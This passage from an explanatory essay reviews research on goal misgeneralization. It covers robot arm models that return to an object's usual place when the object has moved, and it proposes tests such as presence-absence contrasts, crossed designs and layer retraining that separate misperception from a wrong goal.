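OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly ignored the new instruction and carried out the scene's original task. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut. Similarly, Fei and colleagues had earlier found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the grocery tasks when given a blank instruction.

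The three π models responded to the new instruction, but usually went to where the requested item had been in its own demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. All six models had made the same error in the first test, so that test alone could not have revealed this difference between them.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, got a different result for π0.5. When they requested another item in the same scene, the arm went for the original target in 86.5 percent of trials and the requested one in 13 percent. Part of the difference may come from the choice of scenes. The ten items share two usual places, so in some scenes both shortcuts lead to the original target. This can't explain the whole difference, though, because the instruction shortcut should also have sent the arm to a third item fairly often, which almost never happened.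 Which shortcut π0.5 takes may therefore depend on details of its training or of the test. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with real arms, π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8 percent of trials.

### Attention from a name to an object

To find out whether the models still located a moved item, Zhang and colleagues measured attention. These networks divide their input into tokens, such as pieces of words and small patches of the image. In each layer, tokens gather information from one another, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. The researchers compared the weight that an object's name gave to the patches showing the object with the weight it gave to an average patch:

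$$\text{name attention}=\frac{\text{mean weight from the name to the object's patches}}{\text{mean weight from the name to all patches}}$$

A value of 1 means that the name draws no more on the object's patches than on the rest of the picture.

The three π models started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, PaliGemma's attention from the bottle's name shifted to the new position. Attention also shifted in π0.5, where the share on the new position rose from 0 to 30 percent, but it did not shift in π0 or π0-FAST.

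Name attention in π0.5 averaged 6.38 over nine moved objects. When the instruction named a different object, attention to the same patches fell to 1.30, so the high value depended on the name and not just on how noticeable the object was. In π0, the average was 0.79 with the correct name and 0.85 with another. In π0-FAST, it was 1.23 with the correct name and 0.63 with another, so a weak link between names and objects may remain in that model.

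Before training on LIBERO, the general version of π0.5, which had trained on other robot data, still had strong name attention, while the general versions of π0 and π0-FAST had lost it. All three then trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, which therefore did not create the difference, although they taught all three models where the objects usually stand.

### Cutting two pathways

High name attention in π0.5 does not show that the information reaches the arm. The instruction can affect the arm's movements through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens receive information from the instruction and pass it to the tokens that produce the movements. In the direct pathway, the movement tokens receive information directly from the instruction.

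Zhang and colleagues cut each pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the images and the instruction unchanged. If the network located the moved object but did not use that information, cutting the grounding pathway should not change where the gripper closed. If the information helped guide the arm, the gripper should close on the object less often after the cut.

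The researchers ran 200 episodes per condition across five tasks with moved items. In two of the tasks, the item was moved to a place where other items usually sit, so the arm could have gone there out of habit. They therefore did not count closes on the item in those two tasks as evidence that the model had located it. Excluding them lowers the count for the uncut π0.5 from 43 to 29.

| Model and cut | Closed on the moved item | Closed at its usual place | Completed the task |
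|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no cut | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| π0.5, grounding pathway cut | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| π0.5, direct pathway cut | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| π0.5, both cut | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| π0, no cut | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0, grounding pathway cut | 0 | 126 | 22 |
| π0, direct pathway cut | 0 | 198 | 0 |

The last column includes the two tasks that the stricter count leaves out, so it can exceed the first.

In π0.5, the grounding pathway guided the arm to the moved item, and the direct pathway steered it back to the usual place. Cutting the direct pathway added 35 closes, but these depended on the grounding pathway, since cutting both left only 4. So π0.5 had often detected the item even when the arm went to the wrong place.

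In π0, cutting the direct pathway changed almost nothing. Cutting the grounding pathway moved 72 of the 200 gripper closures to the other usual place, which suggests that this pathway had helped choose a familiar place rather than locate the object.

Tests on the original scenes would have hidden the conflict in π0.5. With the item in its usual place, π0.5 closed on it in 249 of 250 episodes after the direct cut and in 213 of 250 after the grounding cut, so either pathway was usually enough. These rates also show that neither cut had simply broken the network.

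The researchers then checked what the direct pathway carried by sending a different instruction through it. In a task where the orange juice had been moved, the image tokens still received the correct instruction, but the movement tokens received the instruction for another item. The arm went to that item's usual place in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the movement tokens received the correct instruction or no instruction.

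### Strengthening the signal that locates the object

If π0.5 has already located the moved object, strengthening that signal should help the arm reach it without further training. The network plans ten movements at a time, starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. Let v be the direction of the adjustment at one step. Zhang and colleagues measured each pathway's contribution by recomputing v with that pathway blocked:

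$$v_g=v-v_{\text{grounding blocked}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{direct blocked}}.$$

For this purpose, they blocked only the link from object names to the main camera's image tokens in the grounding pathway. They then replaced v with

$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d,$$

which amplifies the grounding contribution and removes the direct one.

When all ten grocery items were moved, the adjustment raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 closed on the requested item from 22.0 to 52.6 percent. In 153 of the 500 episodes, the adjusted model reached an item that the original had missed from the same starting state, and it never missed one that the original had reached. For the milk, successes rose from 0 to 46 of 50 episodes. The researchers chose the factor of 5 partly using some of the same tasks and starting states, but in episodes with different tasks and starting states, the success rate still rose from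 18.2 to 42.5 percent.

The adjusted model kept its original weights, and nobody told it where the items were. The milk result would be hard to explain if the original network had no information about the milk's new position. Amplifying the effect of the whole instruction worked less well. The gripper closed on the moved alphabet soup only 5 times out of 50, down from 21, and most of the other closes were on the butter, which now stood in the soup's usual place. This is what we would expect if the instruction also strengthens the pull toward that place.

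The method did not help with the BBQ sauce when it had moved 22 centimeters. Neither the original nor the adjusted model closed on it in any of 50 episodes. In all ten frames the researchers checked, the sauce's patches received more attention under some other item's name than under its own. The grounding contribution also did not point reliably toward the sauce. The network made the same outward error with both items, but it had probably located the milk and not the sauce. When the sauce had moved only 12 centimeters, the adjustment raised the rate from 50 to 100 percent.

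How far the object has moved also matters. In a separate set of tasks, the unadjusted π0.5 reached 24 percent of objects that had moved more than 30 centimeters, and the adjusted version 50 percent. When the researchers replaced the grounding contribution with a push in the object's true direction, the figure was 81 percent. Some misses therefore seem to come from a signal that is too weak or imprecise to redirect the arm over a long distance.

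### Attention is weaker evidence than intervention

An attention weight shows how much one token draws on another, but not what information passes between them or whether it affects the action. Cutting the direct pathway in π0.5 more than doubled the number of times the gripper closed on the moved item, yet in the median episode the movement tokens' attention to that item was only 1.04 times its previous level. Someone who monitored only this attention would have missed a large change in behavior.

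Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* when they added corrections to an arm's instruction after the arm had failed. Five models differed by a factor of 2.5 in their attention to the corrections, but none clearly benefited from the content of the corrections. For three of the models, correct advice rescued 12.8 percent of failed episodes and deliberately reversed advice rescued 11.8 percent. Trying again with different random numbers rescued 28.2 percent.

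Low attention is also weak evidence that a network cannot locate an object, because the information could pass through other tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed only the object's name in the instruction and measured how much each image token changed. In π0.5, the tokens for the named objects changed more than the rest of the image, and in π0 they changed less. With the adjustment that helped π0.5, π0 closed the gripper on the moved item only 6 times in 500 episodes. These results make it likely that π0 seldom connects a name to an object's new position.

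But π0 does respond to objects to some extent. It reached 42.5 percent of those that had moved less than 20 centimeters, though none that had moved farther. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an arm can go to a familiar place and make small corrections based on what is nearby, without locating the named object from a distance.

Decoding information from a network has similar limits. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the requested object from a model's instruction tokens. The classifiers were nearly perfectly accurate, even though the arm usually took something else. Because those tokens come from a sentence that names the object, this is good evidence that the network retained the request, but not that it had located the object. In an example with π0.5, the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, and the model's attention stayed on the tomato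 sauce. They note that their attention and decoding results do not establish a cause. The example may also be unrepresentative, because BBQ sauce was an exception in the tests of name attention.

Cutting a pathway, like swapping activations in the maze network, directly tests what causes the behavior, but the cuts don't fully separate recognition from habit. The instruction tokens already contain information from the image, so the direct pathway is not purely verbal, and image tokens can also carry information about familiar places. Zhang and colleagues applied the cuts to only two models, with one simulated arm.

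### What a goal means after imitation

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing an agent's behavior with the reward it trained on. A model that learns only from demonstrations has no such reward. In a simple version of imitation training, the network minimizes

$$\sum_t \lVert \pi(o_t,\ell)-a_t\rVert^2,$$

where o_t is the observation at time t, ℓ is the instruction, a_t is the movement in the demonstration and π(o_t, ℓ) is the movement the network produces. This measures how closely the network copies the movements, not whether the soup ends up in the basket. The designers' goal is implicit in their choice of demonstrations and explicit only in the instruction.

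If the soup is always in the same place, going to the soup and going to that place require the same movements. Training therefore does little to favor one over the other, as with the ball and the opponent's paddle in *Pong*. Adding a reward does not necessarily help. RIPT-VLA, whose training also included reinforcement learning, did about as well as OpenVLA-OFT when the layout changed.

The way researchers label demonstrations may make this worse. Park and colleagues note that each recording usually has a single instruction, which stays the same while the arm approaches, grasps and carries the object. They suggest that networks learn to treat the instruction as a label for the whole task. To test this, they trained five kinds of model on the same recordings, but with descriptions of the movements in each segment. The arms then followed the direction given in a correction in about 84 percent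 of episodes, compared with about 53 percent for the original models and 50 percent by chance. This result supports their explanation as it applies to instructions about how to move. However, the added descriptions did not consistently raise task success, and the researchers did not test whether they stop arms from returning to an object's old place.

Asking which one goal π0.5 learned is therefore misleading. When the milk has been moved, one part of the model's computation steers the arm toward the milk and another steers it toward the milk's usual place, and the second usually has the stronger effect. "Go to the usual place" describes the behavior well, but it leaves out the influence toward the milk that the cuts revealed.

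Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more strictly, requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal, and their definition divides these failures differently. The π0.5 network can reach the moved milk without any change to its weights, so its failure fits the definition. The evidence suggests that π0 lacks the capability, because neither the cuts nor the adjustment revealed an ability to locate distant objects by name.

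The BBQ sauce case is harder to classify. Other researchers trained a version of π0.5 further, and it closed on the moved sauce in 98 percent of episodes. The extra training may have brought out an ability to locate the sauce that the network already had, or taught it that ability.

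## Tests that separate misperception from a wrong goal

The robot arms made the same wrong reach for different reasons, and researchers could tell the reasons apart only by changing the scene, the instruction and the network separately. The same approach works for other trained agents. Tests that need only new levels or a look at the agent's input take the least work, so it makes sense to run them before tests that alter or retrain the network. The example is again the warehouse cart that drives past an orange barrel to the loading door.

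### Competence and the suspected proxy goal

If the cart can no longer drive, it has a capability failure, and its route is poor evidence of any goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used two measurements to check for this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one of their games, a mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top left corner in most or all of the training mazes, but could be anywhere in the test mazes.

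They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Here θ is the level, R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy reward and V is the expected reward of policy π. A maze with the cheese in the corner meets this condition, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese.

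The agents earned a high true reward on non-distinguishing levels, so they had learned to get through mazes. The researchers then scored them on the test mazes as if reaching the corner had been the goal, although no agent had trained on that reward. Agents that did badly at reaching the cheese did well on this score, so they were going to the corner rather than wandering.

A mouse that wanted cheese but could recognize it only in the corner would produce the same two results. The measurements are good evidence against a capability failure, but they don't distinguish misperception from a wrong goal.

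The proxy score also depends on guessing the right proxy. In another game, the mouse spent one key on each chest it opened, and the researchers suspected it valued the keys themselves. They found this goal hard to define as a reward, so they counted the keys it carried. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so carrying more than three keys suggested the mouse was collecting too many. But a mouse that failed to notice how few chests there were might also collect too many.

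Researchers also need to know the best possible score. Randomly placed walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 percent of the mazes with cheese in the corner and 7 percent of the test mazes, so even a perfect agent would fail in those.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly aimed to prevent the problem. Their preferred methods concentrate training on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the corner game, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents unless about 10 percent of the training mazes had cheese elsewhere. With the regret-based methods, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. As with the random coins in CoinRun, the success of this training doesn't show whether the original fault was misperception or a wrong goal.

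### The pixels the agent receives

Next, researchers can save two versions of the observation, one with the object and one without, as the network receives them after any shrinking or conversion to gray. If subtracting one array from the other gives zero everywhere, the agent cannot respond to the object, so passing it is no evidence of what the agent values. This check would have revealed the disappearing lines in the maze with the yellow gem. The check needs to cover many levels, because an object may vanish in only some of them.

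The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem because their agents receive a 15-by-15 grid with separate layers of ones and zeros for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Rendering cannot hide the cheese or make it look like something else, but the network may still make little use of the cheese layer.

In a third game, the cheese sat on a dish in most training mazes, but the two were in separate places in the test. The cheese had one layer and the dish had six identical ones. When the dish had only one layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust. With more layers, ordinary training was much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish.

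A simple detector illustrates why. Suppose it adds up the cheese layer c and the six copies of the dish layer d, each with its own weight:

$$s=w_0c+\sum_{i=1}^{6}w_i d.$$

When the cheese is on the dish, all seven inputs are 1, so training adjusts all seven weights equally. If the weights start at zero, they stay equal, and a dish alone will produce six times the response of cheese alone. The detector therefore responds only weakly to the cheese, even though both objects are clearly visible in the observation.

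### Measuring an agent's eyesight

Even when the object changes the observation, the change may be too small for the network to use. Psychologists measure human eyesight by making a target smaller or fainter until the person can no longer identify it. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) applied this method to trained agents in Psychlab, a simulated laboratory inside a three-dimensional game. The agent faces a large screen and answers by turning to look at its choice.

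Leibo and colleagues tested an agent called UNREAL with a standard eye-test symbol, a ring with a gap in it. The agent earned a reward for reporting where the gap was. The symbol became smaller as the agent succeeded and larger if it failed too often. Plotting accuracy against size gives a psychometric curve, which shows the smallest size at which the agent can reliably locate the gap.

At the same resolution of 84 by 84 pixels, a human identified smaller symbols than UNREAL did. The pixels therefore contained information that the agent couldn't use, perhaps because its convolutional layers skip some positions as they scan the image. Leibo and colleagues conclude that resolution alone does not determine how well an agent sees. UNREAL was also less accurate than the human at moderate contrast, but more accurate at the lowest contrast levels. The researchers tested only one person, an expert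 from their own team, but the comparison shows that people cannot safely judge what the agent can see by looking at the shrunken image.

The engineers could test the cart similarly by changing the barrel from blue to orange in small steps and recording how often the cart reaches it. A sharp drop would show which colors make a difference, but not why. Psychlab rewarded UNREAL for every correct answer, so UNREAL's errors were unlikely to come from a different goal. The cart has no such incentive to approach a barrel it recognizes, so the same curve could come from a growing tendency to avoid orange or a growing failure to recognize the barrel.

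### The presence-absence contrast

To find out whether the barrel affects the cart's actions, the engineers can erase it from an observation and run the policy again. One measure of the difference is

$$\Delta=\frac12\sum_a\bigl|\pi(a\mid o)-\pi(a\mid o^-)\bigr|,$$

where o is the observation with the barrel, o⁻ is the same observation without it and π gives the probability of each action a. The result ranges from 0, when the barrel makes no difference, to 1, when it changes the cart's behavior completely. If the cart turns into the barrel's aisle with probability 0.6 when the barrel is there and 0.1 when it isn't, and otherwise drives on, Δ is 0.5.

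The best places to measure this are turnings where the barrel ought to affect which way the agent goes, because an average over the whole warehouse could hide a large effect at one turning. Averaging may have hidden the effect of the activation swaps in the cheese maze in the same way. The measurement should also use the action probabilities instead of the critic's estimate, which did not always match what the policy did in CoinRun.

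A shift toward the barrel is good evidence that the cart detects something there and is attracted to it. A shift away suggests that it detects something it avoids, but it may have mistaken the barrel for a shelf. Almost any change to the picture can disturb a network slightly, so the engineers should also test an irrelevant patch of about the same size and brightness.

If nothing changes, the cart may not detect the barrel, or it may detect the barrel but not respond to it. The engineers should first check whether the policy already gave its action a probability close to 1. A drop in that probability from 0.999 to 0.99 gives a Δ of only 0.009, but it reduces the odds of the action by a factor of about ten. If the network has memory, they should also erase the barrel from earlier frames, since the network may have detected it there.

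They can then make the same comparison inside the network. If the layers just before the choice of action respond to the barrel, and a simple classifier can use their activity to distinguish barrels from other objects in the aisle, indifference becomes a more likely explanation. If the barrel has no effect on those layers, the cart cannot act on it, whatever its goal.

### The lone-object test

An agent may choose the more noticeable of two objects even if it is worth less. In another Psychlab task, UNREAL earned 2 points for looking at a target and 1 point for looking at a second object, the lure. It tended to learn to choose the target when the two were the same size, but the lure when the lure was larger.

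Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how convolutional networks learn. The network applies the same weights across the whole image and adds up the adjustments from every position, so a large object can change the weights faster than a small one. UNREAL may have settled on the lure before it learned much about the target. In versions without a lure, it learned to find a small target, though more slowly than a large one. This kind of network could therefore detect small targets, and it is hard to tell from the agent's choices alone whether it failed to register the target or registered it and preferred the lure.

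A lone-object test presents an object without competitors. The orange barrel's main competitor is the door, which the engineers can't simply remove, but they can block the route to it or start the cart beside it. If the cart then reaches the barrel much more often than it reaches an invisible one, it must register the barrel and be attracted to it. In that case, it drove to the door earlier either because the door attracted it more or because the barrel signal was too weak to compete.

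If the cart reaches the barrel no more often than the baseline rate, then again it may either fail to see the barrel or see it and not pursue it. A success can also be misleading, since the cart might approach any object in an otherwise empty warehouse. The engineers should repeat the test with an object that was never a goal, such as a crate. They should also record the cart's route, because a thorough search can lead it to a barrel it never recognized from a distance.

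### Crossing appearance with position

The engineers repainted the barrel and moved it at the same time, so they can't tell which change caused the failure. A crossed design tests every combination of old and new appearance with old and new position. The table gives invented success rates for two carts, with 100 trials for each combination. As a baseline, both carts succeed 20 percent of the time when the barrel is in the aisle but invisible.

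| Barrel | Both carts, beside the door | Cart A, in the aisle | Cart B, in the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 99% | 95% | 20% |
| Orange | 99% | 20% | 20% |

The results beside the door show only that the carts can still drive there. A cart that never looks for barrels would also reach an orange barrel beside the door, so the 99 percent figure is not evidence that either cart recognizes one. The aisle results are much more informative.

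Cart A reaches the blue barrel in 95 percent of trials in the aisle, so it isn't simply heading for the door. Allowing for accidents, it goes there on purpose in about

$$\frac{0.95-0.20}{1-0.20}\approx 94\%$$

of trials. Moving the barrel made little difference, but painting it orange lowered the rate to the baseline. This points clearly to appearance as the cause. It doesn't establish misperception, because the cart may recognize orange barrels perfectly well and have learned to seek blue objects. A blue crate would help to test this. If the cart passes the crate, a general attraction to blue is unlikely. If it goes to the crate, it may be attracted to blue or have mistaken the crate for a barrel.

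Cart B fails with both blue and orange barrels, so the new paint can't fully explain its failure. It may have learned to go to the door, or it may have learned to go to barrels but recognize them only beside the door. The engineers also can't conclude that orange paint has no effect on cart B. Its success rate with blue barrels was already at the baseline, so the test couldn't show whether orange paint lowers it.

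Here the engineers need to compare cart B's behavior with and without the blue barrel in the aisle. If the barrel makes the cart somewhat more likely to enter the aisle, the cart detects the barrel there, and the door may attract it more strongly. If the barrel makes no difference, the engineers have to look for signs of it in the network's internal activity.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a detailed version of the position test. For each training method, they ran one trained mouse in 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. They then colored each square on a map by how well the mouse did when the cheese was there. Some maps had squares where the mouse did badly, which they call "blind spots". Despite the name, these may not reflect a fault of vision, since a mouse that saw the cheese but preferred the corner could produce the same map.

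Moving an object usually changes its surroundings too. The barrel in the aisle no longer has a door beside it, just as the moved coin in CoinRun no longer had a wall beside it. The engineers can separate the change in position from the change in surroundings by building a dummy door frame around the barrel. If the cart now goes there, they should remove the barrel and leave the frame, to check whether the frame alone attracts the cart.

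### Restoring recognition

A more direct test restores the agent's ability to recognize the object and changes nothing else. Researchers often do something like this in object-goal navigation, where a simulated robot has to find a named kind of object, such as a potted plant, in an unfamiliar building. Many of these robots use a separate network, a segmentation model, to label each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The simulator has the correct labels, so researchers can substitute them for the model's guesses.

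*Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (2020) reports that correct labels raised the success rate of a system called SemExp from 54.4 to 73.1 percent. In most of the remaining failures, the robot never found the object. The effect of labeling errors depends on the buildings. In *PONI* (2022), using predicted labels instead of correct ones lowered success by 14.9 percent in one collection of scanned buildings and by 45.4 percent in another.

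Researchers can also degrade a perfect detector gradually. *How To Not Train Your Dragon* (2023) describes a test that added increasing amounts of artificial error to the correct labels a system received. When half the labels were wrong, the system kept less than half of its original performance on all three measures. A test like this can show how much misperception it takes to cause a given number of failures.

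Recent systems still misperceive their targets. In 43 percent of the failures in *StopWatch* (2026), the perception model was wrong about whether the target was in view, and in another 26 percent it was wrong about the target's distance. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) attributes 68 failures in 1,000 test runs to the object detector, most often because it mistook a bed for a sofa. Only 17 failures came from robots getting trapped in narrow spaces.

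These robots make the test unusually easy to interpret. In *PONI*, for example, the robot uses only its map of labeled objects to determine when it has found its target and should stop. A robot built this way pursues whatever its detector labels as the target, so researchers have little reason to doubt its goal.

An improvement from correct labels can still have an unexpected cause. *Stubborn* (2022) reports a success rate of 56.5 percent for SemExp with correct labels on a different set of tasks. The improvement came from removing false detections, where the robot mistook something else for its target, and not from better exploration. If correct labels helped the cart, the engineers would also need to check whether it had stopped missing real barrels or stopped chasing objects it mistook for barrels.

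*Stubborn* also scrambled the object labels that SemExp used to plan its exploration, and in another test gave the planner the wrong target, such as a toilet instead of a table. Each change lowered performance by only 2 percent. The SemExp paper had concluded that the planner learned where objects tend to be, but this result suggests that it made little use of the labels, and that even a perfect detector would therefore do little to improve its planning.

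Researchers sometimes assign causes just by watching failures, which is less reliable than testing. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (2023) classifies 13 of 100 failures as "recognition failure", in which the robot sees the object clearly but does not go to it. "Sees" can mean only that the object was in the camera's view. The definition of recognition failure also fits the CoinRun agent running past the coin, a failure that others attribute to a wrong goal.

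*Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) has a similar category, called "Detection", for robots that did not go to the target even though a separate input measuring how much of the view the target fills was positive. Because the network had received this direct evidence of the target, the fault may have been in how it used the information rather than in detecting the object, despite the category's name.

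The cart is a single network with no separate detector to replace. Painting the barrel blue again would restore recognition, but it would also restore the color the cart may have valued, so either explanation could account for the cart reaching the barrel. A better test is to find the network's internal signal for a barrel and strengthen it while the barrel stays orange, as researchers did with the robot arm that missed the milk. This is the opposite of the edit that blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. If the cart still drives to the door when a strong barrel signal reaches the layers that choose its actions, a wrong goal becomes much more likely. The strengthened signal should stay within its normal range, which the edits to the cheese-tracking channel exceeded.

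### Retraining early or late layers

Hüyük and colleagues retrained an agent's later layers and then its whole network to estimate how much each contributed to a failure. Engineers can also retrain one part at a time, including the early layers alone. If retraining one part fixes the failure, that might indicate what was wrong.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained different layers of image classifiers after the data changed. When blur or noise corrupted the images, retraining only the first block of layers beat retraining the whole network by almost 3 percentage points. When the images stayed the same but the correct answers changed, retraining only the last layer worked best. The first case resembles misperception, and the second resembles a wrong goal.

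A small network shows why the location matters. Let

$$f(x)=v^{\top}\varphi(Bx),$$

where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the last layer's and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a reversible distortion A turns every picture x into Ax. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes it:

$$v^{\top}\varphi(BA^{-1}Ax)=v^{\top}\varphi(Bx).$$

Retraining only v may not be enough, because the old first layer may discard information from the distorted picture. If the pictures stay the same but the correct output changes sign, as when something attractive should become repellent, replacing v with −v fixes the problem. Retraining only B can fail in this case, because φ never produces a negative number, so no choice of B can make the output negative if all the weights in v are positive.

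Lee, Chen and colleagues tested the idea in a larger network by adding noise to the weights of one part of an image classifier and then retraining one part. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Part retrained | First block damaged | Second block damaged | Third block damaged | Last layer damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
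| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |

Retraining the damaged part always worked well, and retraining another part usually did not. The exception was damage to the last layer, which retraining the third block repaired just as well as retraining the last layer itself. This worked because the third block could learn to send signals that the damaged layer would handle correctly. A successful repair therefore suggests where the fault lay but doesn't prove it.

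The same thing could happen with the cart. Suppose its goal is to reach the door, and engineers retrain its early layers with a reward for reaching orange barrels. Those layers could learn to represent an orange barrel as a door. The cart would then go to the barrel, and the engineers might conclude that they had fixed a recognition error, even though the later layers still steered it toward doors. A failed repair can also be misleading if the engineers stopped training too early or used too little data.

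There is a cheaper way to estimate which layers need to change. For each layer, researchers can divide the size of the adjustment that training calls for by the size of the existing weights:

$$\text{relative gradient norm}=\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

where g is the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the adjustment, and θ is the layer's weights. In the experiments with added noise, this ratio was consistently higher in the damaged part. But these were image classifiers with damage in a known place. An agent's fault may be spread over many layers.

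### Reading the policy directly

Researchers can read what a policy does when it is a small decision tree instead of a neural network. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and the results lead to an action. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains such trees by reinforcement learning.

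One test used DistShift, a grid game where the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Each question in the decision tree was about one square of the agent's three-by-three view, such as whether it contained lava. The tree earned an average reward of 0.939, close to a neural network's 0.951.

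The tree amounted to two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which made the agent follow the wall, and don't step into lava. These rules were enough to reach the corner, but they didn't include looking for the goal or finding a way around the lava. The researchers could therefore predict that the agent would get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava, and it did. Neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have read the reason from their weights. After the researchers retrained with random positions, the new tree included rules for identifying the goal and walking into it.

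Marton and colleagues describe the original failure as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck better fits the definition of capability failure. The tree also provides no evidence that the agent recognized the goal and rejected it. If the goal square doesn't affect any of the agent's choices, the agent hasn't learned to approach it or avoid it.

This test works only if the tree is the agent's actual policy. Researchers often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree can behave very differently from the network. In a pendulum-balancing task where scores closer to zero are better, a neural network scored −191 and a small imitation tree scored −1,251. SYMPOL avoids this problem by training the tree directly, and its tree scored −323.

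In DistShift, the agent's input lists what each square contains, so the decision tree doesn't have to recognize objects from pixels. Reading the tree can show whether the policy uses a label such as "goal", but not whether a camera-based policy would recognize a goal in a new color. A tree that branched on thousands of separate pixels would be much harder to read.

### Is a new test display itself a distribution shift?

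One objection to these tests is that they create the problem they are supposed to diagnose. The cart never trained in a warehouse that was empty except for one barrel, so the emptiness might confuse it and make it fail a lone-object test. The 2021 study of coin detectors had a similar problem, because the levels with moved coins also lacked the two squares that show the character's speed.

The engineers can reduce this risk by running the same test with a blue barrel. If the cart goes to the blue barrel in the empty warehouse but ignores the orange one, emptiness alone can't explain the difference. If it ignores both, the test has failed and provides no evidence about orange barrels. The presence-absence contrast carries less of this risk because only the object changes, although erasing a barrel that was always present in training may also make the scene unfamiliar.

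Leibo and colleagues avoided unfamiliar displays by training the agent on each test. They compare this to experiments with monkeys, which also have to learn the task through rewards because nobody can explain it to them. The training may take months, and the monkeys may develop new perceptual skills. Training a cart on orange barrels during the test could similarly teach it to recognize them, so the result would show what the network can learn instead of what it could already do. Engineers can limit this by freezing the network and training only a small new output that reports whether a barrel is present.

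### Does the question have an answer?

A deeper objection is that a neural network has no separate beliefs and desires, because the same weights may help both to recognize an object and to determine what the agent does about it. On this view, there is no fact about whether the cart failed to recognize the barrel or did not have it as a goal, and researchers can use whichever description is convenient.

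But the two descriptions predict different behavior once recognition is restored. If the cart was attracted to barrels but failed to recognize this one, it should go to the orange barrel when a clear barrel signal reaches the layers that choose its actions. If it had the wrong goal, it should still drive to the door despite receiving that signal. Engineers can observe which happens without finding a part of the network that represents the goal.

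This reply works only when researchers can restore recognition without changing valuation. The objection is correct for the simple detector for cheese and dishes, which responds six times as strongly to a dish as to cheese. Multiplying the cheese input by more than six would make the detector favor the cheese. We could describe that change as making the cheese easier to see or more valuable, and both descriptions would predict the same behavior.

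Many trained networks fall between this detector and a robot with a separate segmentation model. If strengthening the internal signal, substituting correct labels and improving the image each make an agent go to the object, misperception is a good description of its original failure. If only some of these changes work, researchers can still report how the agent responds to each, but there may be no single answer to whether it misperceived the object or had the wrong goal.
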